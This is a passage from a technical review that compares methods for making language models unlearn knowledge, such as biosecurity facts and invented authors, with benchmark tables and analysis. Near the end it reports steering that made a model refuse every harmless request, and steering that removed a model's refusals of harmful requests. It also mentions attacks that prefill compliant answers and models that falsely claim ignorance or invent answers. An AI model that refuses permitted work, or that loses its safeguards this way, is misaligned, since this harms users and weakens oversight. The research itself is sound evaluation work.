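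MOLLM's results show that choosing an update direction that conflicts with none of the loss gradients is not enough to protect the rest of the model. Pan and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B to stop giving harmful answers, a task closer to changing behaviour than to removing facts. MOLLM uses cross-entropy and KL as retain losses and replaces gradient ascent with the bounded forget loss $-\log(1-(1-\epsilon)p)$, where $p$ is the target token's probability and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. The gradient of this loss with respect to the token's logit is roughly $p$, so it shrinks as the token becomes unlikely. The share of harmful answers fell from 79% to 3.5%, and a fluency score based on prediction loss, where lower is better, went from 1.75 to 1.69. When they replaced the bounded loss with gradient ascent but kept the common descent direction, the updates still never conflicted with any of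 the three gradients, yet the fluency score rose to 4.27. Following that direction is guaranteed not to increase any of the losses only when steps are very small, and gradient ascent produced large gradients that made training hard to control.

*Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that the combination rule matters. It kept the cross-entropy retain loss and changed only how that loss was combined with the forget loss. It tested PCGrad, applied separately to each module of the network, and a new rule called SAGO. For each weight, SAGO uses the forget gradient if the two gradients have the same sign and the retain gradient if they don't. The table gives MMLU accuracy after unlearning WMDP's biosecurity knowledge. Accuracy before unlearning was 59.8%.

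| Forget loss | No retain loss | Weighted sum | PCGrad | SAGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 24.7% | 25.1% | 53.0% | 54.1% |
| NPO | 30.8% | 38.2% | 55.4% | 56.0% |
| SimNPO | 27.1% | 26.7% | 56.4% | 57.4% |

Accuracy on the biosecurity questions fell from 64% to between 24% and 33% in every case, so the gains in MMLU did not come from a failure to unlearn. When the losses were combined as a weighted sum, the retain loss was almost useless for two of the three forget losses. Facts close to the target remained hard to protect. On RWKU, the score for neighbouring facts fell from 85 to 57 even in the best run, which combined SimNPO with SAGO.

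### Changing the data instead of the gradients

Zhong and colleagues argue that part of the problem comes from the training texts. The forget set may consist of book chapters while the retain set consists of short questions, so the two gradients reflect differences in format as well as subject. They consider three goals together: forgetting the target while keeping general ability, answering questions about neighbouring subjects, and resisting prompts that supply the start of a compliant answer. With mixed formats, the cosine similarities between the goals' gradients in the last three layers of Llama-3.2-3B were only 0.04 to 0.08. The similarities became strongly positive after a language model rewrote all the texts as questions and answers.

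When similarity is near zero, a small step for one goal leaves the others almost unchanged, so the goals don't conflict. The benefit of the shared format is that a step for one goal can help another.

Their method also drops the split between forget and retain losses. It extends DUET's matching of a prompted teacher's logits, with a separate prompt $c_k$ for each goal $k$ and a second sum:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_{v\in T_K} s\big(z_\theta(v \mid x) - z_0(v \mid c_k, x)\big) + \alpha \sum_{v\in S_K} s\big(z_\theta(v \mid x) - z_0(v \mid c_k, x)\big)\Big].$$

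Here $T_K$ and $S_K$ are the top $K$ tokens of the teacher and the student, and $s$ is a Huber-type penalty like DUET's. The second sum covers tokens that are still in the student's top $K$ but not in the teacher's. The training data also pair each forbidden subject with a similar permitted one.

On the Harry Potter half of MUSE, Zhong and colleagues compared this with NGDiff and MOLLM, which they extended to all three goals:

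| Method | Forget set | General questions | Neighbouring subjects | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.1 | 84.3 | 57.3% | 70.5% |
| NGDiff | 13.6 | 83.3 | 37.7% | 17.9% |
| MOLLM | 19.9 | 83.6 | 57.4% | 69.2% |
| Zhong and colleagues | 2.7 | 78.1 | 58.5% | 12.5% |

The first two columns are ROUGE scores. The new method forgot far more and kept its knowledge of neighbouring subjects, but it lost six points on general questions, while the other two lost about one. NGDiff and MOLLM trained without the standardised data, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the data from that of the loss. Another test suggests that the second sum adds relatively little. With DUET's one-directional loss on the same data, the forget score was 3.2, the general score was 74.0 and the attack rate was the same, at 12.5%.

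## Which level forgets most for the least damage?

No level does best on every test. For removing biosecurity knowledge that a model learned in its original training, activation-based RMU usually preserves more of the model's other abilities than text-based methods such as NPO, but it also removes less of the knowledge. In tests of forgetting invented authors, a text-based method beats RMU in one comparison, and RMU beats most text-based methods in another. Few comparisons include distribution-based methods.

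### Twelve methods on one biosecurity test

Fan and colleagues ran the main comparison on WMDP's biosecurity questions. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and used biosecurity texts as the forget set and general Wikipedia text as the retain set. They trained the model with each method for 125 steps, using four texts per step, and tuned the learning rate and the retain weight.

They measured forgetting by multiple-choice accuracy and by the entailment score, the share of free-form answers that imply the correct one. They measured utility on three multiple-choice tests (MMLU, MathQA and TruthfulQA) and two that require written answers (GSM8K for school maths and IFEval for following instructions). The table leaves out four variants designed to resist attacks.

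| Method | Level | Entailment score | Same, judged by GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 70% | 62% |
| SimNPO | text | 0% | 0% |
| NPO | text | 2% | 1% |
| GradDiff | text | 3% | 1% |
| IDK+AP | text | 7% | 8% |
| RMU | activation | 16% | 12% |
| RR | activation | 18% | 15% |
| DPO | text | 24% | 25% |
| ELM | distribution | 38% | 31% |

The text-based methods that only lower the probability of the true text caused the most forgetting, but they also reduced performance on the two writing tests far more than the activation-based methods did. Multiple-choice tests showed only part of this damage. On MMLU, models scored 46% after unlearning with NPO, a text-based method, and 60% with RMU, an activation-based one.

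Fan and colleagues ranked the methods on four measures (forgetting and utility, each in multiple-choice and free-form versions) and averaged the ranks. RMU came first, even though this scheme favours methods that break the model, because half of the average rank measures forgetting and a model that can no longer write a sensible answer counts as having forgotten. The ranks also ignore the size of the differences between methods.

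Fan and colleagues also varied the settings of RMU, SimNPO and DPO and plotted forgetting against utility. This is stronger evidence than a single score per method because it lets readers compare methods at equal utility. As long as utility stayed reasonable, RMU achieved more forgetting for the same loss of utility. SimNPO could push forgetting further, but with a much greater loss. Activation-based methods can also push forgetting too far. TAR, an RMU variant hardened against tampering, brought the entailment score to 0% but did clearly worse than RMU on the writing tests.

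A second experiment compared only NPO and RMU, on the larger Qwen2.5-14B.

| Measure | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP accuracy (lower is better) | 36% | 32% |
| Entailment score (lower is better) | 28% | 34% |
| MMLU | 72% | 76% |
| MathQA | 51% | 53% |
| GSM8K | 0% | 90% |
| IFEval | 14% | 45% |

NPO did more damage than the other method on both models. It also forgot more on Llama, which might explain the damage there, but on Qwen the two methods forgot about equally and NPO still left the model unable to solve any written maths problems. This loss barely showed in the MMLU and MathQA scores.

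Fan, Liu and colleagues, who created SimNPO, had found a similar pattern on Zephyr-7B. Accuracy on the biosecurity questions fell from 65% to 32% with RMU and to 26% with both NPO and SimNPO. MMLU fell from 59% to 57% with RMU, 48% with SimNPO and 44% with NPO. NPO and SimNPO therefore reduced biosecurity accuracy by six points more than RMU, to the level of guessing, but also reduced MMLU by 9 to 13 points more.

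*Beyond Forgetting* got a different result on WMDP. It paired gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and DPO with two retain losses each, KL divergence and a squared distance. MMLU fell by 2.5–3.5% with the paper's own activation-based method, by 3.5–4% with DPO and by 4–6% with gradient ascent. NPO and SimNPO reduced MMLU by 1–1.5% less than the activation-based method did. MMLU was the only measure of utility in this comparison, so it could have missed the kind of damage that Fan and colleagues found in written answers.

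### Invented authors

Wang and colleagues, who devised the G-effect, compared methods on TOFU and gave every method a KL retain loss. Each cell of the table lists extraction strength first on the retained authors, where it should stay high, and then on the forgotten authors, where it should be low. WGA is Wang and colleagues' text-based method that weights each token by its probability.

| Model | Authors to forget | Original | NPO | WGA | RMU |
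|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 | 2 | 0.44 / 0.60 | 0.27 / 0.09 | 0.36 / 0.03 | 0.24 / 0.09 |
| Phi-1.5 | 10 | 0.44 / 0.56 | 0.09 / 0.13 | 0.30 / 0.02 | 0.22 / 0.00 |
| Phi-1.5 | 20 | 0.44 / 0.48 | 0.09 / 0.10 | 0.35 / 0.00 | 0.03 / 0.05 |
| Llama-2-7B | 2 | 0.83 / 0.80 | 0.48 / 0.12 | 0.67 / 0.08 | 0.24 / 0.09 |
| Llama-2-7B | 10 | 0.83 / 0.77 | 0.17 / 0.08 | 0.47 / 0.01 | 0.13 / 0.00 |
| Llama-2-7B | 20 | 0.83 / 0.83 | 0.13 / 0.14 | 0.66 / 0.03 | 0.26 / 0.02 |

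WGA beat NPO on both forgetting and retention in every row. Models unlearned with WGA forgot about as much as those unlearned with RMU and retained far more, so the best method on this test is text-based.

Wang and colleagues also conclude that NPO outperformed RMU everywhere except with 20 authors on Llama-2-7B. Their extraction scores give this only weak support. RMU forgot more than NPO in all six settings, if only slightly in the first. NPO kept more in four of them, and RMU was better on both counts in the other two. (RMU's scores for two authors are identical to four decimal places on both models, so one set may be a copying error.)

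The same study's second measure of forgetting, forget quality, ranks the methods differently. When Llama-2-7B had to unlearn ten authors, NPO had a much better forget quality than WGA, although neither came close to the 0.05 threshold. TNPO, the token-by-token version of NPO, had exactly the same forget quality as the model before unlearning, even though its extraction strength on the forgotten authors had dropped from 0.77 to 0.02. Extraction strength is best when removal is complete, whereas forget quality improves as the model becomes more like one that never saw the authors.

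*Learning What to Forget* reports a much better result for RMU on the same benchmark. It tuned every method with the same procedure on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with 20 authors to forget. RMU scored 85.9 overall, well ahead of all the preference-based methods (NPO and its relatives) and behind only the paper's own method, which scored 91.7.

### A ranking that turns over with the scoring rule

Dorna and colleagues compared eight methods on 20 TOFU authors with Llama-3.2-1B, using ten measures and 27 tuning runs per method. They grouped the measures into three scores between 0 and 1. The forgetting score combines extraction strength with three other measures of memorised answers. The privacy score uses four tests of whether an outsider could tell that the model had trained on the forget set, and it is highest when the results match those of a retrained model. The utility score combines TOFU's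 model utility with the fluency of answers about the forgotten authors. The last two columns give the harmonic means of all three scores and of forgetting and utility alone.

| Method | Level | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | All three | Without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | text | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| RMU | activation | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| UNDIAL | distribution | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
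| AltPO | text | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| NPO | text | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| Refusal training | text | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| DPO with refusals | text | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| GradDiff | text | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.01 | 0.87 |

GradDiff ranks last under the rule that counts the privacy score and first under the other rule. Only the privacy score penalises it for removing so much that its behaviour on the forget set no longer resembled that of a model never trained on the authors.

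The retrained model scored 0.31 on forgetting and 0.99 on utility. The harmonic mean is 0.47, which would rank this ideal outcome below six of the eight methods. A rule without the privacy score is therefore a poor guide for anyone who wants to imitate retraining. It may still suit a developer who wants to remove dangerous knowledge and doesn't care whether the result looks natural.

Luck also contributed to SimNPO's first place. Dorna and colleagues chose each method's settings by the two-part score, on which SimNPO reached only 0.49. It ranked first on the three-part score because the most it could forget without losing utility happened to be about as much as the retrained model forgets. Methods that did better on the two-part score, such as AltPO and GradDiff, forgot more than the retrained model and ranked lower.

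### Where each method changes the model

Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, looked for damage inside the model as well as in its answers. They used three sets of texts: the forget set, neighbouring texts from the same field that the model should still know, and general Wikipedia text. For each set $C$ and each weight $\theta_i$, they calculated how sensitive the prediction loss $\mathcal{L}$ is to that weight:

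$$F_i(C;\theta) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x\in C}\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x;\theta)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2.$$

Their main measure, CoFi (short for Concept Fisher), is the relative change in this whole list of sensitivities when unlearning turns the weights $\theta$ into $\theta'$:

$$\Delta\mathrm{CoFi}(C) = \frac{\|F(C;\theta)-F(C;\theta')\|}{\|F(C;\theta)\|}.$$

A companion measure, CHess, does the same with second derivatives, which describe the curvature of the loss. The *adjacency gap* is the CoFi change on the forget set minus the change on the neighbouring texts. A precise method should have a large positive gap, because it changes how the model processes the forget set but not how it processes the neighbouring texts.

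Ataee and Triantafillou sort runs into four classes. A run is a "no-op" if every change is below 1.5%, and "globally destructive" if general text changes nearly as much as the target field. The remaining runs are "partially localized" if the gap is positive and "collateral dominant" if it is zero or negative.

Twelve methods were applied to WMDP on Llama-3.1-8B. The last two columns of the table give the drop in accuracy, as a percentage of the original accuracy, on WMDP and on three neighbouring MMLU subjects (virology, college biology and computer security). A drop of 55–59% means the model is guessing.

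| Method | CoFi, forget set | CoFi, neighbours | CoFi, general text | Accuracy drop, forget set | Accuracy drop, neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 7.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 48% | 28% |
| Adaptive RMU | 6.4% | 6.6% | 0.5% | 54% | 49% |
| NPO | 6.1% | 12.2% | 1.9% | 29% | 16% |
| SimNPO | 6.6% | 11.6% | 2.2% | 32% | 23% |
| DPO | 7.6% | 17.8% | 0.2% | 9% | 7% |
| Gradient ascent | 4.2% | 6.9% | 15.3% | 55% | 57% |
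| GradDiff | 2.8% | 4.7% | 11.4% | 55% | 59% |

Of the twelve methods, only RMU had a clearly positive gap, but it was only one percentage point, and the error margins overlapped. NPO, SimNPO and DPO changed the neighbouring field about twice as much as the target. Gradient ascent and GradDiff changed general text most of all. RSV, an activation-based method, had no effect.

NPO compares better with RMU on accuracy. For each percentage point lost on the neighbouring subjects, RMU removed 1.7 points of the target knowledge and NPO removed 1.8. RMU forgot more overall, but no more selectively by this measure. Sensitivities can change without any loss of knowledge, and across the twelve methods the adjacency gap had almost no correlation with the corresponding gap in accuracy ($r = -0.13$). Ataee and Triantafillou don't claim that one predicts the other.

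The perplexity results are easier to interpret and support Fan and colleagues. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities that a model gives to each token of a text. On the neighbouring texts, RMU raised perplexity about a hundredfold and NPO by a factor of $10^{30}$. On general text, neither changed it much. The model trained with NPO lost only 16% of its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the neighbouring subjects, but it gave almost no probability to ordinary writing about them.

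A method's class depends on the model and the dataset. RMU hardly changed Qwen3-32B, while on Zephyr-7B it changed the neighbouring field at least as much as the target. NPO was precise on the Harry Potter half of MUSE, where CoFi on Llama-3.1-8B changed by 13.3% on the forget set and 0.03% on the neighbouring texts.

### Why the rankings disagree

Part of the disagreement arises because TOFU and MUSE test the removal of recently added knowledge, while WMDP tests the removal of knowledge from the original training. Ataee and Triantafillou found almost no change in sensitivity on TOFU for most methods, and suggest that undoing recent fine-tuning may need only a small adjustment.

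Fan and colleagues' results fit this explanation. On the Harry Potter half of MUSE, NPO reduced the knowledge score to 2 on the forget set and kept it at 55 on the retain set, while RMU scored 24 and 60. NPO therefore had the better balance on inserted knowledge, although the same team ranked RMU first on WMDP. On Singh and colleagues' little-known historical facts, which the models already knew, RMU again kept more than NPO and forgot less. But RMU's high score in *Learning What to Forget* was also on inserted knowledge, so the distinction between inserted and existing knowledge can't explain every result.

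The choice of utility test matters at least as much. After RMU removed ten authors from Llama-2-7B, extraction strength on the retained authors fell from 0.83 to 0.13, but the same model's TOFU utility fell only from 0.63 to 0.58, which is better than NPO's 0.53. TOFU's retained authors have the same kinds of questions and answers as the forgotten ones, whereas most of MMLU has little to do with biosecurity. RMU tends to disrupt everything similar to its target, so it looks worse on tests of exact recall of similar material than on tests of unrelated subjects. NPO's weakness is fluent writing, which neither MMLU nor extraction strength on the forget set measures.

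Tuning can change a method's score more than switching to a different level does. In Fan, Liu and colleagues' experiments on the Harry Potter half of MUSE, NPO kept a knowledge score of only 24 on the retain set, while Fan and colleagues later reported 55. The 31-point gap between these two versions of NPO is much larger than the 4-point gap between NPO and RMU in the later comparison.

RMU's performance depends heavily on the choice of layer. *Learning What to Forget* got the best RMU result at layer 4 with a target length of 4.39, and attributes RMU's poor results in other studies mainly to badly chosen layers. Wang and colleagues used layer 21 and a length of 2 on Llama-2-7B, an older model with the same number of layers. Dorna and colleagues tried only three layers and three lengths.

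SimNPO may have had the opposite problem in the main comparison. Fan and colleagues searched values of $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1 for both NPO and SimNPO, but SimNPO needs a larger $\beta$ because it divides by the length of the text. Its creators used values between 1.5 and 5.5 on TOFU. At $\beta = 0.1$, the average token probability has to fall to about one in 3.5 billion before SimNPO's push drops below a fifth of its maximum, whereas at $\beta = 2.5$ it only has to fall to 0.4. In the main comparison, SimNPO was therefore close to gradient ascent, which would help to explain both its perfect forgetting and its damage. Ataee and Triantafillou also used 0.1. A small $\beta$ can't be the whole explanation, since Fan, Liu and colleagues searched values up to 7.5 on WMDP and SimNPO still lost 11 points on MMLU.

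Retain losses also differ. Ataee and Triantafillou gave the retain loss a weight of 50 for NPO, SimNPO and DPO but only 1 for gradient ascent and GradDiff, so the "globally destructive" label partly reflects weaker protection. In Xiao and colleagues' experiments, a better rule for combining the forget and retain gradients raised NPO's MMLU score after biosecurity unlearning from 38% to 55%. That 17-point gain is larger than RMU's 13-point advantage over NPO on Zephyr. The choice of retain loss may also explain why NPO and SimNPO did little damage in *Beyond Forgetting*, which used KL or squared-distance retain losses, while Fan, Liu and colleagues used ordinary next-token training.

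Finally, the methods differ in which weights they train. Fan, Liu and colleagues attribute RMU's better utility on WMDP to its updating only layers 5, 6 and 7, while NPO and SimNPO update the entire model. If they are right, a text-based loss might gain part of RMU's advantage by training only those three layers. But their comparison changes the loss and the trained layers together, so it can't separate their effects.

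Two results suggest that the number of trained layers doesn't determine the damage. Dorna and colleagues also restricted RMU to three layers, and it had the lowest utility of their eight methods. Ataee and Triantafillou instead gave RMU and the text-based methods the same small trainable matrices in every layer, and RMU still had the only positive adjacency gap. However, some of the difference comes from the level itself, because RMU's loss can't change the layers above the one where it acts. Testing a text-based loss confined to the lower layers would provide the missing comparison.

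### The level that hardly competes

These comparisons mainly cover text-based and activation-based methods. Wang and colleagues tested no distribution-based method, and the twelve methods Ataee and Triantafillou tested include none of the distribution-based ones described earlier, such as UNDIAL, RKLD or maximum entropy. Among distribution-based methods, Fan and colleagues tested ELM, and Dorna and colleagues tested UNDIAL. *Learning What to Forget* includes JensUn, whose forget loss depends only on the probability of a prescribed refusal.

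ELM left the most knowledge intact of any method in Fan and colleagues' table, and UNDIAL ranked third or seventh of eight depending on the scoring rule. Neither result is strong evidence about distribution-based objectives as a whole, because UNDIAL is only one way to build a target distribution, and ELM brought WMDP accuracy close to chance in the original paper's tests.

The more favourable evidence comes from narrower tests. When Yuan and colleagues made a model forget 20 real people, maximum entropy kept more than twice as much utility on similar people as NPO did with the same retain loss. The experiment didn't include an activation-based method, so we can't use it to rank the three levels either.

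## What does the unlearned model say about what it forgot?

An unlearned model usually answers questions about the forgotten subject with broken text, a confident falsehood or a refusal. Losses that only lower the likelihood of the true text, such as gradient ascent and NPO, tend to produce broken text once training goes far enough. Refusals mostly come from losses that train the model to refuse. Falsehoods can come from training on invented facts, as in AltPO, or from scrambling the activations that the upper layers use to build a sentence, as in RMU. Distribution-based objectives can produce any of the three, depending on the target distribution. In Liu and colleagues' method, even the number of replacement names affects the answer.

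### Broken text and the logits behind it

Fan and colleagues compared the logits of Llama-3-8B-Instruct before and after unlearning, for the four answer letters on WMDP and for the four tokens that each model ranked highest. NPO had lowered all four letters' logits to similarly low values. The choice among them depends on small leftover differences, which is why accuracy is near chance. The top-ranked tokens had much higher logits, but they were fragments, like the "@nate" that the NPO model repeated when it answered a WMDP question. The forget set was plain biosecurity text without answer letters, so the drop in the letters' logits is probably a by-product of a much broader suppression.

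RMU left the logits closer to the original model's but changed the order of the letters so that a wrong one came first. Its reply to the same question, "it is not the way it is added by someone", uses ordinary English words, but Fan and colleagues count both replies as malformed and offer them only as an illustration.

The same loss can also produce different kinds of output for different prompts. In *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked an NPO model a WMDP question about how certain bacteria inject proteins. The model produced only line breaks when asked in English, but wrote a fluent story about a 35-year-old woman's operation when asked in Spanish. They interpret the Spanish reply as a leak of the forgotten knowledge, but the story is unrelated to the question, so it is a better example of a confident falsehood. Their GradDiff model, by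 contrast, printed the same string of slashes and asterisks for a question about a virus protein and for one about when the State of Israel was established.

### Where the removed probability goes

Sometimes the unlearned model still gives the true answer in other words. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains this by a "squeezing effect". Probabilities must add up to one, so the probability that the forget-set answer loses goes to other answers, mostly those that were already likely. These are often restatements of the same fact.

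A small example shows how strong the effect can be. A model is asked which language the invented author Hsiao Yun-Hwa writes in, and it has only three possible answers, each with its own logit. The table shows gradient ascent on the first answer with a step size of 1.

| Answer | Start | After 3 steps | After 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| In English, to reach a global audience (forget set) | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.03 |
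| Mainly in English | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.93 |
| In Mandarin | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Either answer that names English | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.96 |

Each step raises the logits of the other answers in proportion to their probability. The restatement starts out three times as likely as the Mandarin answer, so it gains more at every step. After six steps the forget-set answer has a probability near zero, yet the model is as likely as before to reveal the fact. NPO multiplies the same gradient by a shrinking weight, so it follows the same path in smaller steps.

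Li, Wang and colleagues found this pattern on TOFU with 20 authors to forget. NPO cut the probability of the true answer about Hsiao Yun-Hwa from 0.98 to 0.06 and its ROUGE score from 1.00 to 0.20, but the model still replied, "She mainly writes in English." They then sampled many answers from the original model, sorted them by likelihood and had another language model judge how close each was in meaning to the true answer. The most likely fifth were the closest. The NPO model's answers were slightly less close than that group, but much closer than a retrained model's. During training, both gradient ascent and NPO at first raised the probability of the most likely group. NPO kept it high, while gradient ascent later destroyed it along with everything else, so a single ascent run can restate the forgotten answer at one stage and produce broken text at a later one.

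Some of their examples are weak. One question mentions that the author grew up in Taipei, and the reply counts as a leak partly because it mentions Taipei. A model that knows nothing about the author would also be likely to guess English. A reply that gives the invented book title "The Village That Vanished" is much better evidence, since hardly any model would guess it.

Their remedy is to lower the probability of these likely alternatives as well. The token-level version, BS-T, replaces the single true token $y$ with a mixture:

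$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BS\text{-}T}} = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\Big[\sum_v t_v \log p_v\Big], \qquad t = (1-\lambda)\,e_y + \lambda\, q.$$

Here $q$ is the model's own prediction, limited to its $k$ most likely tokens and rescaled to add up to one. The optimiser treats $t$ as fixed. Li, Wang and colleagues argue that this pushes the whole neighbourhood down, but the gradient supports a weaker claim. If the top $k$ tokens together have probability $S$, a step raises the logit of an alternative $v$ among them in proportion to

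$$p_v\left(1 - \frac{\lambda}{S}\right).$$

With the paper's tuned values, $\lambda = 0.2$ and $k = 10$, the alternative's logit still rises unless the ten most likely tokens hold less than a fifth of the probability. When those tokens hold nearly all of it, BS-T is gradient ascent with a 20% smaller push, so the three answers above would follow the same path as before. Smoothing $q$ with a temperature, which the paper mentions as an option, would change this. In the reported runs, the likely alternatives became steadily less likely, so something besides this direct effect must be lowering their probability, perhaps the weights that different answers share.

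The sequence-level version, BS-S, addresses restatements more directly by sampling a few complete answers from the model and adding them to the forget set. On Llama-3.1-8B, the harmonic mean of forgetting and utility for ten TOFU authors was 0.60 with BS-S, 0.58 with BS-T and 0.53 with NPO. For 20 authors, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.64, 0.63 and 0.63. On the Harry Potter half of MUSE, both BS versions reduced the two memory scores to zero. A retrained model scores 0.14 and 0.30, so both versions removed more than retraining would.

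The judge's similarity ratings for the two methods are hard to use because the printed instructions define 5 as both success and identical to the answer the model should have forgotten. A higher rating could therefore mean either better or worse forgetting. The sample answers are clearer. On the question about Hsiao Yun-Hwa, the BS-T model confidently but falsely wrote that her works are mostly in "the Taiwanese dialect", and the BS-S model produced a long, garbled sentence that names no language. Neither answer included an admission of ignorance. Garbled text isn't necessarily safe, since the RMU model's reply to this question was nonsense that ended with "lies in English".

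### Does the model admit that it doesn't know?

*Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines honest unlearning to include admitting ignorance. On retained subjects, the model should keep both its knowledge and its honesty. On forgotten subjects, it should have lost the knowledge, say that it doesn't know, and keep to that answer when the user asks again. The model is dishonest if it confidently states the forgotten fact, invents a substitute, or declines at first but then answers a rephrased or follow-up question.

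This standard differs from imitating a retrained model. A retrained model mostly hallucinates about the TOFU authors left out of its training data, so it is dishonest by this definition.

The main test uses about 1,200 WMDP biosecurity questions. The rejection rate is the share that the model declines to answer. After each refusal, the experimenters ask whether the model is really sure that it doesn't know, and a "yes" or another refusal counts as consistent. Multiplying the rejection rate by the share of consistent replies gives the rate after two rounds. These are the results for Zephyr-7B:

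| Method | Declined at first | Declined in both rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| RMU | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| Maximum entropy | 3.6% | 3.1% |
| BLUR (a variant of RMU) | 8.8% | 6.6% |
| RMU, then IDK+AP | 63.4% | 26.2% |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.9% | 45.4% |
| BLUR, then ReVa | 64.3% | 63.0% |

RMU and maximum entropy hardly ever led to an admission of ignorance. Asked about Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because of its heart risks, the RMU model produced a made-up description. The text-based methods that only lower likelihood did no better. On a second model with 8 billion parameters, the rejection rate was 0.2% for both NPO and GradDiff and zero for SimNPO. IDK+AP, which trains the model to refuse, reached 15% on that model but only about 5% after the follow-up. Accuracy on the multiple-choice questions stayed at its pre-unlearning level of 71%, so most of the knowledge was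 still present.

The follow-up is a weak test, because a model that tends to answer "yes" to anything would pass it. The original Zephyr, which can answer many of the questions, confirmed 83% of its few refusals. The training data for IDK+AP also make it less clear what counts as honesty, because some of the stock replies state that the model cannot discuss biological warfare, which expresses unwillingness rather than ignorance.

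A second test adds "I don't know" as option E to the multiple-choice questions. After unlearning with NPO, the 8-billion-parameter model chose this option 71% of the time, but it chose E just as often when Gu, Du and colleagues replaced the text with "I like the weather in California". When they shuffled the option's position in tests on Zephyr, the NPO model chose "I don't know" 19% of the time and the irrelevant sentence 18%, about what guessing would give. This fits the logits that Fan and colleagues observed. If unlearning lowers the logits for the letters A to D, the model will choose E by default, whatever text follows it.

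ReVa, the paper's own method, changes RMU's target. Gu, Du and colleagues gave a model already trained with RMU 20 unanswerable questions, such as the number of neurons in a particular stranger's brain, and averaged its activations just before it replied that it didn't know. They then trained the model to move forget-set activations towards this average instead of a random vector. Running RMU first matters, because when they skipped it and trained only towards this average, the model declined about 2% of the questions and its WMDP accuracy stayed at 65%.

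The ReVa model also refuses less often as a conversation goes on, with its rejection rate falling from 64% to 25% over five rounds of paraphrased follow-up questions. On the multiple-choice test, it chose "I don't know" about 3% of the time, no more often than it chose the irrelevant sentence. ReVa has taught the model a way of replying in conversation rather than a general ability to recognise what it has lost.

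### The target direction has side effects

ReVa works because directions among a model's activations can correspond to behaviours. *Beyond Forgetting* tests this systematically. For each behaviour, its experiments train a linear classifier on activations from two contrasting sets of prompts and use the classifier's weights as a direction $w$ of length 1. The forget loss then pulls the activation $h$ of each forget-set text towards one of two targets:

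$$h^{\text{orig}} + c\,w \qquad \text{or} \qquad h^{\text{orig}} - c\,(h^{\text{orig}}\cdot w)\,w.$$

The first target adds the behaviour and the second removes it. The retain loss is the same as RMU's and uses general Wikipedia text. The control is a random direction, which is almost certainly unrelated to $w$.

| Direction and test | Model | Original | Random direction | Chosen direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
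| Refusal added: harmless requests refused | Llama-3-8B | 4% | 5% | 100% |
| Refusal removed: harmful requests refused | Llama-3-8B | 98% | 98% | 2% |
| Positive sentiment added: negative reviews labelled correctly | Zephyr-7B | 83% | 77% | 44% |
| "Name the capital" added: correct capitals without instructions | Zephyr-7B | 25% | 11% | 69% |
| Worked examples added: school maths solved without examples | Qwen2.5-7B | 10% | 7% | 47% |

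These tests are unrelated to biosecurity and cybersecurity, the subjects of the forget set. A developer who steers dangerous knowledge towards refusal may therefore end up with a model that refuses everything. MMLU would not reveal the problem, because the Llama model that refused every harmless request still scored 62.5%, against 63.8% before unlearning. The row on harmful requests is more worrying, because someone could present a model as safer based on its lower WMDP score even though the same training had removed its refusals.

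Spillover on this scale is avoidable. The ReVa model also moved towards a refusal direction, yet it answered as many general-knowledge questions as the original model (1,592 and 1,591) and followed instructions 95% of the time. The two studies differ in how they found the direction, which layer they used and how strongly they pushed, so it is unclear which difference kept the refusals from spreading.

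A random direction is not always neutral either. With one of them, Mistral-7B answered neither "positive" nor "negative" for 93% of the positive reviews. The gains in ability can also come with drawbacks. The Qwen model that solved more maths problems lost 13 points on MMLU and still answered 42% of the WMDP questions correctly.

Adding the same directions while the model runs, without any training, also changed its behaviour but did not selectively reduce WMDP accuracy. Unlearning therefore requires the training, and the direction determines which other behaviour changes accompany it. *Beyond Forgetting* concedes that its methods may only mask the knowledge.

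### Specifying the answer and the reason for it

Liao and colleagues try to settle the model's reply in advance. Their method, targeted reasoning unlearning (TRU), pairs each forget-set text $x$ with a written chain of reasoning $r$ and a final reply $s$. DeepSeek's reasoning model writes both, following a prompt that tells it to decline logically, avoid the content of the question and suggest something constructive. The loss is

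$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TRU}} = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(r \mid x) - \log p_\theta(s \mid r, x)\big] + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GradDiff}}.$$

The first part is ordinary training on the reasoning and the reply, and the second is GradDiff. The idea is that a model that has learned why a question is off limits can recognise related questions that never appeared in training, while a model trained on a stock refusal learns only to refuse.

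A DeepSeek model also scored the results from 0 to 10. On the biosecurity half of WMDP, the average for relevance, refusal and helpfulness on forgotten subjects was 7.0 for TRU, 1.9 for RMU and about 0.1 for NPO. On retained subjects, TRU and the original model both averaged 4.2 for readability, specificity and logic, though TRU's answers were more readable but less specific and less logical. RMU scored 6.5, well above the original model, which is strange for a measure of what unlearning preserves. The comparison on forgotten subjects also favours TRU by design, because it rewards helpful refusals, which NPO and RMU don't train models to give, and because the judge comes from the same family as the model that wrote TRU's training answers.

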